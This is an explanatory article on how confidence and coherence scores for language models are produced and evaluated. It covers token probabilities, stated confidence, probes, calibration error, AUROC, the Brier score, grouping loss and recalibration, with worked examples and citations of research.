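# Confidence and coherence scores as indicators of an AI system's reliability

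## What confidence and coherence scores are, and what reliability means

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to be the probability that an AI system's answer is correct. A coherence score measures how well several of the system's outputs fit together. Researchers and companies compute both mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems write their mistakes in the same fluent prose as their correct answers, so a reader who doesn't know the subject has little way to tell them apart. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that each get 90% of questions right. If only one of them gives low confidence scores to most of its errors, its users can check the low-scoring answers and rely on the rest. Users of the other model must check every answer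 or accept that one in ten is wrong.

### What a language model's probabilities are about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; software then picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

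p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

No factor exceeds 1, so long answers get low probabilities just because of their length. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces the exact string y, not the probability that the answer is true. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and puts probability 0.4 on "Canberra", 0.25 on "It's Canberra" and 0.15 on "The capital is Canberra" (all the numbers for this question are invented). These strings make the same claim, which gets 0.8 in total, but no single string gets more than 0.4. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using the example of "computer" and "PC", two strings that split the probability of one answer. Lin, Hilton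 and Evans (2022) argue more generally in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities express uncertainty over how to word a claim, whereas a person who says "probably" is uncertain about the claim itself. One can sometimes add up the probabilities of the different wordings, but a complicated claim has far too many to list.

Even the full sum is only the probability that the model will write "Canberra" in some form, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. A model whose training text often repeated the mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia might write "Sydney" with probability 0.9. To find out whether these probabilities match the frequency of correct answers, one has to count how often the model's answers are correct.

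After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually turns it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations and human ratings. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models before this stage are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They say post-training makes calibration worse, even where it raises accuracy.

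### Where confidence scores come from

Token probability is the most direct source, and it works best when there are few possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer should appear and rescales them to sum to 1. If the letter for Canberra has probability 0.60 and the other three letters total 0.20, the score for Canberra is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. For free-form answers, Lin and colleagues describe a method that avoids the wording problem by appending the model's answer to the question, asking whether it is true or false, and taking the probability of the token "True". Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which the providers of leading commercial models often withhold.

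Stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals. The user asks how sure the model is, from 0 to 100, and the model writes "85". The model may also write a hedge, such as "it's probably Canberra", but then somebody has to turn "probably" into a number, and people disagree about which number to use. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence conveyed by each hedged answer in a set. In English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide.

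Sampling agreement scores an answer by how often it recurs when the same question is asked repeatedly. Answers can differ between runs because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. If a system is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times, the score for Canberra is 0.7. Scoring free text also requires deciding which answers count as the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two answers together when each implies the other, then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. They call this spread semantic entropy. It is not quite a confidence score, because it describes the whole set of answers. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve "confidence" for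 the probability that one particular answer is correct and "uncertainty" for the dispersion over all possible answers. If half the runs produce Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.5 whether the other half all produce Sydney or are scattered over fifty towns, but the uncertainty is much higher in the second case.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not expose errors it makes consistently. A model that learned the Sydney mistake from its training text may repeat it ten times out of ten and earn a score of 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such errors. It targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run would have produced something different.

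The last source lies inside the model. While it processes a question, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, layer by layer, and researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from them whether the answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this in about the simplest way possible. They recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything, then let it answer and marked the result. Next they averaged the activations for the questions it got right, and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference *w* between the two averages is a direction pointing from "wrong" to "right", and the score of a new question is how far its activations *h* lie along that direction:

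score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. The result ranks questions from risky to safe, but turning it into a probability would take a further step. The method needs open access to the model and a set of marked answers. The set doesn't have to be large, since 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as 48,540.

A probe's score reflects what the probe was trained to predict. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning. A model can be consistently wrong, so agreement among its answers doesn't show that they are correct. As a control, they also trained a classifier that saw only the words of the question. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, this classifier did at least as well as the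 probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked, so some of what looks like a model's knowledge of its own limits may reflect which questions look hard.

Evidence that one kind of score works is poor evidence that another does, though people tend to treat all these scores as measures of one underlying quantity. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, a probe and sampling agreement on the same questions in five Qwen2.5 models, which are small by 2026 standards. The probe and the sampling measure agreed moderately, but stated confidence had a near-zero correlation of 0.086 with the other two.

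### Coherence between answers

Each of the scores above applies to a single question, but probabilistic coherence is a property of several outputs taken together.

Relational coherence concerns a model's answers to logically related questions. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and, in a separate conversation, 0.6 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". The probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1, but these sum to 1.3, so we can tell that at least one is wrong without looking up the capital. A person who bet at odds matching both probabilities could lose money whether or not Canberra is the capital, an arrangement known as a Dutch book.

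Gaps of this kind are common. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two systems on 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the average difference was 0.293 when measured from token probabilities, which favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities instead, the average difference fell to 0.122. A coherence score therefore also depends on which of a model's probabilities are used to calculate it.

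Temporal coherence concerns how a model's confidence in an answer changes over time, whether before and after a stretch of reasoning, across the turns of a conversation, or from one date to the next. A belief may change when new evidence arrives, but the direction of the change should not be predictable in advance. If a model starts at 0.6 for Canberra and nearly always ends up near 0.8 after thinking, it should have started closer to 0.8. The expected later belief should therefore equal the present one. *Martingale Score* (2025) bases a measure on this condition, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to the sequence of answers a model generates for itself.

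Neither kind of coherence guarantees truth. A model that assigns a probability of 0.1 to Canberra being the capital of Australia and 0.9 to its not being the capital passes the negation test. If it gives the same numbers all day, it also passes the temporal test.

Some evaluation tools use "coherence" to mean something unrelated to probabilities. The coherence evaluator in Microsoft's *general purpose evaluators* measures the orderly presentation of ideas in a response, "independent of factual correctness". Microsoft's programming library has a coherence score from 1 to 5, awarded by an AI model, which Microsoft describes as a measure of readability and user-friendliness. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service, describes a "logical coherence" grade. A judge model checks the response for gaps and contradictions and marks it on a three-point scale,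 and the service then normalises the mark. "Temporal coherence" also has a second meaning. In tempoeval's *Temporal Coherence*, a metric from an open software package, a judge model reconstructs an answer's timeline and scores it from 0 to 1. A perfect timeline scores 1.0, and one in which a person is born after their own death scores 0.0. An answer that dated the founding of Canberra to 1920 and the arrival of parliament to 1935 would have both dates wrong (they are 1913 and 1927). It could still score well, because the events are in a sensible order and the judge model is given only the answer. These grades may be useful to an editor, but they involve no probabilities, and an entirely false answer can receive a high one.

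### What "reliable" can mean

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as a model's capacity to perform its functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially when conditions change. This definition is reasonable for a survey of the field, but it combines accuracy, consistency and robustness, which a score may track separately.

A user reading a single answer wants to know whether it is right, which a probability can't settle. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its scores are useless for picking out errors because every answer gets the same one. To help find errors, scores must be mostly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and they can do this well even if they are all too high. A company choosing between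 two models may care more about which is more accurate on average. Anyone who plans to use a model on new kinds of questions needs to know whether its accuracy, or the usefulness of its scores, will hold up on those questions, which it often doesn't. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the trivia-trained probe also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but it did little better than chance on mathematical word problems.

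There are also two kinds of link between scores and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. An item-level link means that a model's answers with worse scores are more often wrong. A model-level link means that models with better scores are more accurate on average. Someone deciding whether to double-check an answer needs evidence of an item-level link, which a ranking of models can't provide.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models in October 2026. It asked each model for a probability directly and, in separate calls, for the quantities needed to calculate that probability. The gap between the two results measures incoherence. Every problem had an exact solution, so the paper could also measure the error in the direct answer. Within every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because when two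 results for the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The relationship was less consistent across models. GPT-6.1 Sol had both the smallest average gap and the smallest average error, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 on the log-odds scale, and average errors of 0.73 and 0.41.

A pattern in averages can also be much weaker for individual answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 models. The correlation between the two was 0.48 when each score was averaged over each combination of model, task and prompt, but at the level of individual questions it averaged 0.135. The study compares the scores with each other, not with correctness, but a model-level result can mislead in the same way when applied to a particular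 answer.

### A number the chatbot types about itself

Suppose a chatbot ends a reply, unasked, with the line "coherence: 0.93". Unless a program around the model computed and inserted that line, the model generated it like the rest of the reply, one token at a time, as a likely continuation. The model can produce a number that looks like a measurement without anyone having sampled ten answers or compared a statement with its negation. It also isn't clear what the number refers to, since relational coherence requires several answers and temporal coherence requires several moments, but there is only one reply here.

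The confidence scores a model writes out can still be informative, especially if the model has been trained to produce them. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on about 10,000 arithmetic answers, each paired with the model's measured success rate on that type of problem. On new questions with several correct answers, the mean squared error of its stated confidence was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always writing the same number. On multiplication and division problems, the trained model did no better than always writing the same number (0.155 against 0.153).

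Without such training, the typed number may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, write something near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. The Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested wrote 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. The same models could also choose to answer, gaining one point if right and losing two if wrong, or to pass for zero points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.7 points on average, but the models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where they had written 90 or higher.

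Zhang and colleagues therefore advise anyone who relies on stated confidence to validate it first on held-out examples. For "coherence: 0.93", that would mean collecting several hundred replies that end with such a score, grading the answers, and checking whether those scored 0.93 are right more often than those scored 0.6. Expected calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC are the usual measures.

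## How calibration and error detection are measured

To test a confidence score, an evaluator collects answers and records the score for each, along with a 1 if the answer was right or a 0 if it was wrong. All the common measures summarise this list, but they measure different properties of it, so a score can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

### Scores and outcomes

An evaluator must first decide what a confidence score should predict. Usually it is whether the one answer the user sees is correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the share of a model's answers to a question that would be correct if the model answered it many times, estimated from 100 answers per question. The choice affects which scores look good. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in 70 out of 100 runs and Sydney in the other 30. A score of 0.7 on every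 run matches the second target exactly. Scores of 0.95 on the Canberra runs and 0.05 on the Sydney runs miss that target but are far more useful to someone reading a single answer.

Measuring calibration also requires a rule for refusals. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models and treated every refusal or unreadable reply as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence. Dropping those replies would have made models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better calibrated than they are.

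In an invented example, systems A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. A gives every answer a confidence score of 70%. B gives 99% to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 80% to the other 400, of which 130 are right.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, the evaluator sorts answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average score. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. System A has a single point, on the diagonal at (0.70, 0.70). System B has one point slightly below the diagonal, at (0.99, 0.95), and another far below it, at (0.80, 0.325).

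Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

N is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over the bins. A's ECE is 0, and B's is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.214, which is bad by the standards of published comparisons.

ECE uses absolute distances, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. For B, this difference is 0.914 − 0.700 = 0.214, the same as its ECE, because B is overconfident in both bins. The signed difference can be close to zero while ECE is large if a system is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern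 Michael and colleagues found.

### AUROC and selective answering

Somebody who has to find the 300 wrong answers would much rather have B. Its low scores contain 270 of them, while A's scores give no hint where to look. AUROC captures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

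The 700 right and 300 wrong answers form 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For B, the right answer has 99% and the wrong one 80% in 570 × 270 = 153,900 pairs, and the two scores tie in 52,200. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (153,900 + 26,100) / 210,000, or 0.857. For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If B halved all its scores, its AUROC would stay the same.

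Selective answering uses this ranking to decide which answers to withhold. The system, or the software around it, withholds the answers with the lowest scores and may pass those questions to a person. The evaluator reports the accuracy of the remaining answers at a chosen rate of abstention, or plots accuracy across all rates. If B withholds 40% of its answers, the remaining 600 are 95% accurate. If it withholds only 20%, it must choose them at random from the answers scored at 80%, and the rest are 79.4% accurate. A has no basis for choosing, so its expected accuracy stays at 70% however many answers it withholds.

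B's policy works only if somebody has used test data to set the threshold. A user who took B's scores at face value and accepted every answer scored 75% or more would accept all 1,000, and 300 of them would be wrong.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (score_i − outcome_i)²

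A gets 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.210. B gets 0.207. The two systems could hardly differ more in how they fail, yet their Brier scores nearly agree. Splitting the score shows why. Group together the answers that share a score, write c_k for that score, a_k for the group's accuracy and a for the overall accuracy, and

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. It is subtracted because more spread is better. The last term, the base-rate term, depends only on the fraction of answers that are right.

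| | A | B | B after remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores given | 70% | 99% and 80% | 95% and 32.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.214 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Accuracy after withholding 40% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Base-rate term | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.116 |

B's high resolution almost exactly offsets its poor calibration, which is also easy to repair. Replacing 99% with 95% and 80% with 32.5% removes the whole calibration term and lowers the Brier score to 0.116. Remapping can't do the same for A, because A gives the same number whether it is right or wrong. A score can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for spotting errors. A badly calibrated score can spot them well if somebody has marked enough answers to establish how often the answers at each confidence level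 are correct.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. On the 842 questions that had every kind of score, stated confidence looked better because its ECE was 0.037, against 0.070 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and after recalibration their stated confidence stayed at or below 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Stated confidence therefore had a low ECE for much the same reason as system A.

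The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a system minimises its expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. That makes it a better single measure than ECE, but the base-rate term complicates comparisons between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare their models with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected Brier score of somebody who guesses among four options and always states 25%. Their most accurate model was right 82.7% of the time. A model with that accuracy could score 0.143, comfortably better than the baseline, by stating 82.7% for every answer, even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. A fairer baseline for each model is a(1 − a), where a is that model's accuracy.

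### Bins, sample size and rounding

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose a system assigns 91% confidence to 100 answers, all of them correct, and 99% confidence to another 100, of which 90 are correct. With ten equal-width bins, all 200 answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall in separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.09 in each, and ECE is 0.09.

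Narrower bins also have a drawback. Each holds fewer answers, so its measured accuracy varies more by chance. Because ECE uses absolute distances, chance deviations in either direction add to it instead of cancelling out. If system A really has a 70% chance of being right on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its expected ECE is about 0.012 on a test of 1,000 questions, 0.037 on 100 questions and 0.11 on ten.

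Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by fitting curves to the scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers, generating artificial test results from the curves, and comparing the estimated calibration error with the true one, which they could calculate. The usual method, 15 bins of equal width, was badly off, especially for perfectly calibrated models. Bins holding equal numbers of answers did consistently better. When they used the usual estimate to pick the best of three recalibration methods, the choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten classifiers. In a further simulation, detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 only errors above 0.10 showed up reliably. Many language model tests are smaller than that, including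 Confidence Bench with its 200 questions, although its main measure is the Brier score.

The same problem occurs with language models. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew subsets of different sizes from a set of 771 questions. ECE averaged 0.263 (standard deviation 0.038) with 50 questions and 0.240 (standard deviation 0.008) with 500. The second standard deviation is somewhat understated, since any two subsets of 500 out of 771 share many of their questions. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the probe's ECE was 0.034 with ten bins, practically the same as that of stated confidence, but 0.050 with 15 bins, which was clearly worse than stated confidence.

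Statisticians have proposed several ways to reduce the bias. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive limits on the bias for both kinds of bins and use them to find the number of bins that minimizes it. Roelofs and colleagues' method keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models. The method assumes that higher scores go with higher accuracy, but whether that is true of a language model's stated confidence is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

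In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error without bins. Their method relies on the fact that calibration error equals the improvement from the best possible remapping. In the example, B's Brier score fell from 0.207 to 0.116, and the difference of 0.091 is exactly its calibration term. They extend this identity from squared distances to the absolute distances that ECE uses. They fit a remapping on one part of the data and measure the improvement on the rest, so that on average the estimate never exceeds the true error. They also prove that no estimate can be right on average, even in the simplest case. An ECE should therefore always be reported with the number of answers, the binning method and preferably an error range.

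Calibration is especially hard to measure for stated confidence because models round their scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models asked for a number from 0 to 100 each used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and that each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. This leaves most bins empty or nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers don't help when one score covers more than half of the answers, because the evaluator has to put identical scores into different bins. Michael and colleagues put answers with a score of exactly 1.0 in a separate bin, which at least keeps claims of certainty apart from claims of 95%. Rounding also limits error detection. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68% of its answers, and no threshold can separate the 21% of those that were wrong from those that were right.

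### Grading errors

A program can grade multiple-choice questions and sums by comparing the answer with a key. Grading free text takes judgement, which researchers mostly leave to software. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviews 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published from 2020 to 2026. Of these, 61 graded answers automatically, using another language model, a count of shared words or a measure of similar meaning. Only 14 of the 61 checked the grader against human judgement.

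Occasional grading errors don't average out, even when more answers are collected. Suppose the grader of systems A and B gets a random 10% of the verdicts wrong. For each system, the answers it marks as right include 63% of the total that are right and 3% that are wrong, so measured accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, and A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.04. B's AUROC drops from 0.857 to 0.767, while A's stays at 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) proves that random errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 and leave it unchanged only if the score was already useless, so grading errors do the most harm to the best scores.

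A known error rate can be corrected for, at least where accuracy is concerned. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) inverts the arithmetic:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

Here s₁ is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and s₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the example, (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 recovers 0.70. Estimating s₁ and s₀ requires a set of answers marked by people, and the set must be larger the closer the grader is to guessing.

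Grading errors that correlate with the confidence score are more dangerous than random ones because they can make the score look better than it is. If a grader marked as correct only the 30 wrong answers to which B gave 99% confidence, B's AUROC would rise to 0.911. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) treats these errors separately from random ones. Its main example of a cause is answer length, which can influence both the grader and the score.

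Ilia and Aziz tested how much the choice of grader affects the ranking of confidence and uncertainty scores. They had people mark the answers of four small models to 300 trivia questions, ranked seven scores by AUROC, and then repeated the ranking with automatic graders. For Llama 8B on ambiguous questions, the best score by human marking was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. That score's average rank was 1.4 with graders that agreed well with people and 6.4 with poor graders. A single setting could change how well a grader performed. On one set of questions, a word-overlap measure did well with a pass mark of 0.1 but only moderately with 0.3. The human marking is also open to dispute, since two annotators agreed less often on the ambiguous questions than on the plain ones.

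Ghosh and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with human judgments on 200 answers. The two agreed on 195, and the other five were correct mathematical answers that the software had rejected because of their formatting.

### Partly right answers

Scoring an answer as 1 or 0 also loses information when the answer is partly right. If a model fills in a table of 100 numbers and gets 99 of them right, this scoring counts the whole table as wrong, and a confidence of 95% counts as a serious mistake.

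*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), which studies language models that mark students' work, uses the C-index, an extension of AUROC that accounts for the size of errors. Among pairs of answers with errors of different sizes, it measures how often the answer with the larger error also has the higher uncertainty.

Another approach is to score each part of an answer separately. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built tasks with long answers that have only one correct form, such as the product of two matrices, so a program can check every entry. They distinguish an AUROC that pools entries from all answers from one that compares entries only within the same answer. Suppose a model multiplies an easy pair of matrices, gets nine of ten entries right and gives all ten a confidence score of 0.9. On a hard pair,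 it gets one of ten right and gives them all 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each product is 0.5. The scores indicate which product is less reliable, but not which entries in either product are wrong.

Across more than 50 models, Amit and colleagues found that scores often failed to separate right entries from wrong ones, even where they worked tolerably for whole rows. This result is trustworthy because the answers were checked exactly. For the same reason, it may not carry over to essays or medical advice, where a sentence can be right in more than one way.

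### Subgroups behind a good average

A bin with the right average can still contain groups with very different accuracy. Suppose half of system A's questions are about well-known people, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about obscure people, where it is right 50% of the time. Its score of 70% for every question matches its average accuracy, so the reliability diagram shows one point exactly on the diagonal. But the score is 20 percentage points too low for questions about well-known people and 20 points too high for questions about obscure ones.

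Statisticians call the cost of this grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, use a split of the Brier score that makes it visible:

Brier = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss is the average squared difference between each answer's true probability of being right and the average probability for all answers with the same score. For system A, the three parts are 0, 0.04 and 0.17. The last part would remain even if A's score for each answer equaled its true probability of being right.

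Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people, and scored each answer by how well it agreed with repeated answers. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, the scores were satisfactory for Americans and French people and far off for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Even so, they estimated a grouping loss of only 0.0021 for these questions, compared with a calibration loss of 0.0134. Their estimate of grouping loss is a lower bound, since the method finds only differences between the groups it examines, and large errors on a small group barely change an average over everyone.

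To find groups of questions that nobody had identified in advance, researchers trained a decision tree on the model's internal representation of each question. They then recalibrated each group separately, which lowered the Brier score and the grouping loss. The method requires access to the model's internals and enough marked answers in every group, but the groups with few marked answers are often the poorly calibrated ones.

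### Recalibration and its transfer to new questions

Remapping B's scores was easy because B uses only two. For real scores, researchers fit a curve to a set of marked answers. Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T. Platt scaling fits two numbers:

log-odds(new) = a × log-odds(old) + b

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that temperature scaling changes ECE but keeps the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. The same holds for Platt scaling if the slope a is positive. A negative a reverses the order, which helps only if higher scores originally went with more errors. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it never reverses the order of two answers, though it can give the same score to answers that had different ones. Unless a is negative, recalibration corrects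 the scores a user reads without improving the system's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant, so it can never move a score from above 50% to below it. B's 80% would have to come down to 32.5%, which temperature scaling can't do. Platt scaling can make this correction exactly, with a = 1.15 and b = −2.32. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same limit in real models. For Gemma3-1B, which stated high confidence on science questions that it mostly got wrong, ECE was 0.687 before recalibration, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression also did well on ECE, but it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, which leaves fewer possible thresholds for withholding answers.

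Results on isotonic regression conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that it was unstable on small sets of marked answers and that Platt scaling was best overall. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often gave the largest improvement on mathematical questions, in many cases with as few as 50 marked answers. The results differ partly because, for scores taken from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, Ma, Schell and colleagues compared isotonic regression with temperature scaling, which has the limit just described. They used Platt scaling proper on only one score, where it performed about as well as isotonic regression.

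*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) argues that recalibrated scores should stay reliable on new questions of the same kind as the marked ones. They may not stay reliable on other questions, and grouping loss helps to explain why. A curve fitted to one mixture of questions is correct only for that mixture. For example, if system A moves from a set with 50% obscure people to one with 80%, its accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. The system hasn't changed and still states 70% confidence, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.12.

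Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic calibration curves on either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or GSMHard, a harder set, and applied them unchanged to other datasets. Each confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer.

| Curve fitted on | Applied to | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 |
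| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 |

Llama answered 82% of the GSM8K problems and 35% of the GSMHard problems correctly, with token probabilities close to 1 on both. A calibration curve fitted on GSMHard lowers such scores to about a third, which is far too low for GSM8K. A curve fitted on GSM8K lowers the GSMHard scores too little, but it still helps because they were much too high. The worst result came from applying Qwen's curve to Llama. Qwen's scores on GSM8K are almost exactly 1, so a curve fitted to them is probably based on very little data for scores even slightly lower. Ma and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to marked answers from the same model, on questions of the same difficulty, as those it will be used for. A company whose users change what they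 ask has to keep marking new answers and refitting the curve.

### Calibration in published evaluations

The usual measures need only a score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct, which most benchmarks already provide. But developers rarely report these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included one, but later reports left it out.

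One proposal is to make calibration a standard part of evaluation. Every benchmark result would come with a calibration score, leaderboards would have a column for it, and reviewers would treat its absence as they treat missing training settings. One argument for this is that scientists use language models to grade other models, write training data and choose which examples to label, and an overconfident model passes on its mistakes in all three uses. A complementary proposal would change benchmark scoring so that a confident wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". At present both usually earn zero, so training a model to score well encourages it to guess.

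There is a strong case for reporting how well confidence scores work, but a single metric is not enough. Some researchers consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it does not measure whether the scores match the actual rate of correct answers. The example of A and B suggests the opposite for a company that wants to send doubtful answers to a person. Ranking the systems by ECE alone would put A first, although B would serve that company better. Reporting the Brier score, AUROC and overall accuracy together would show what each system is good for, and all three can be calculated from the same list of scores and verdicts.

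Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard measuring calibration for long answers as an unsolved problem. When many different replies would be acceptable, no single text's probability can serve as the confidence, and correctness is no longer binary. They see grouping answers by meaning as a starting point. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses this grouping to compute an ECE, with the share of sampled answers in the largest group as the confidence.

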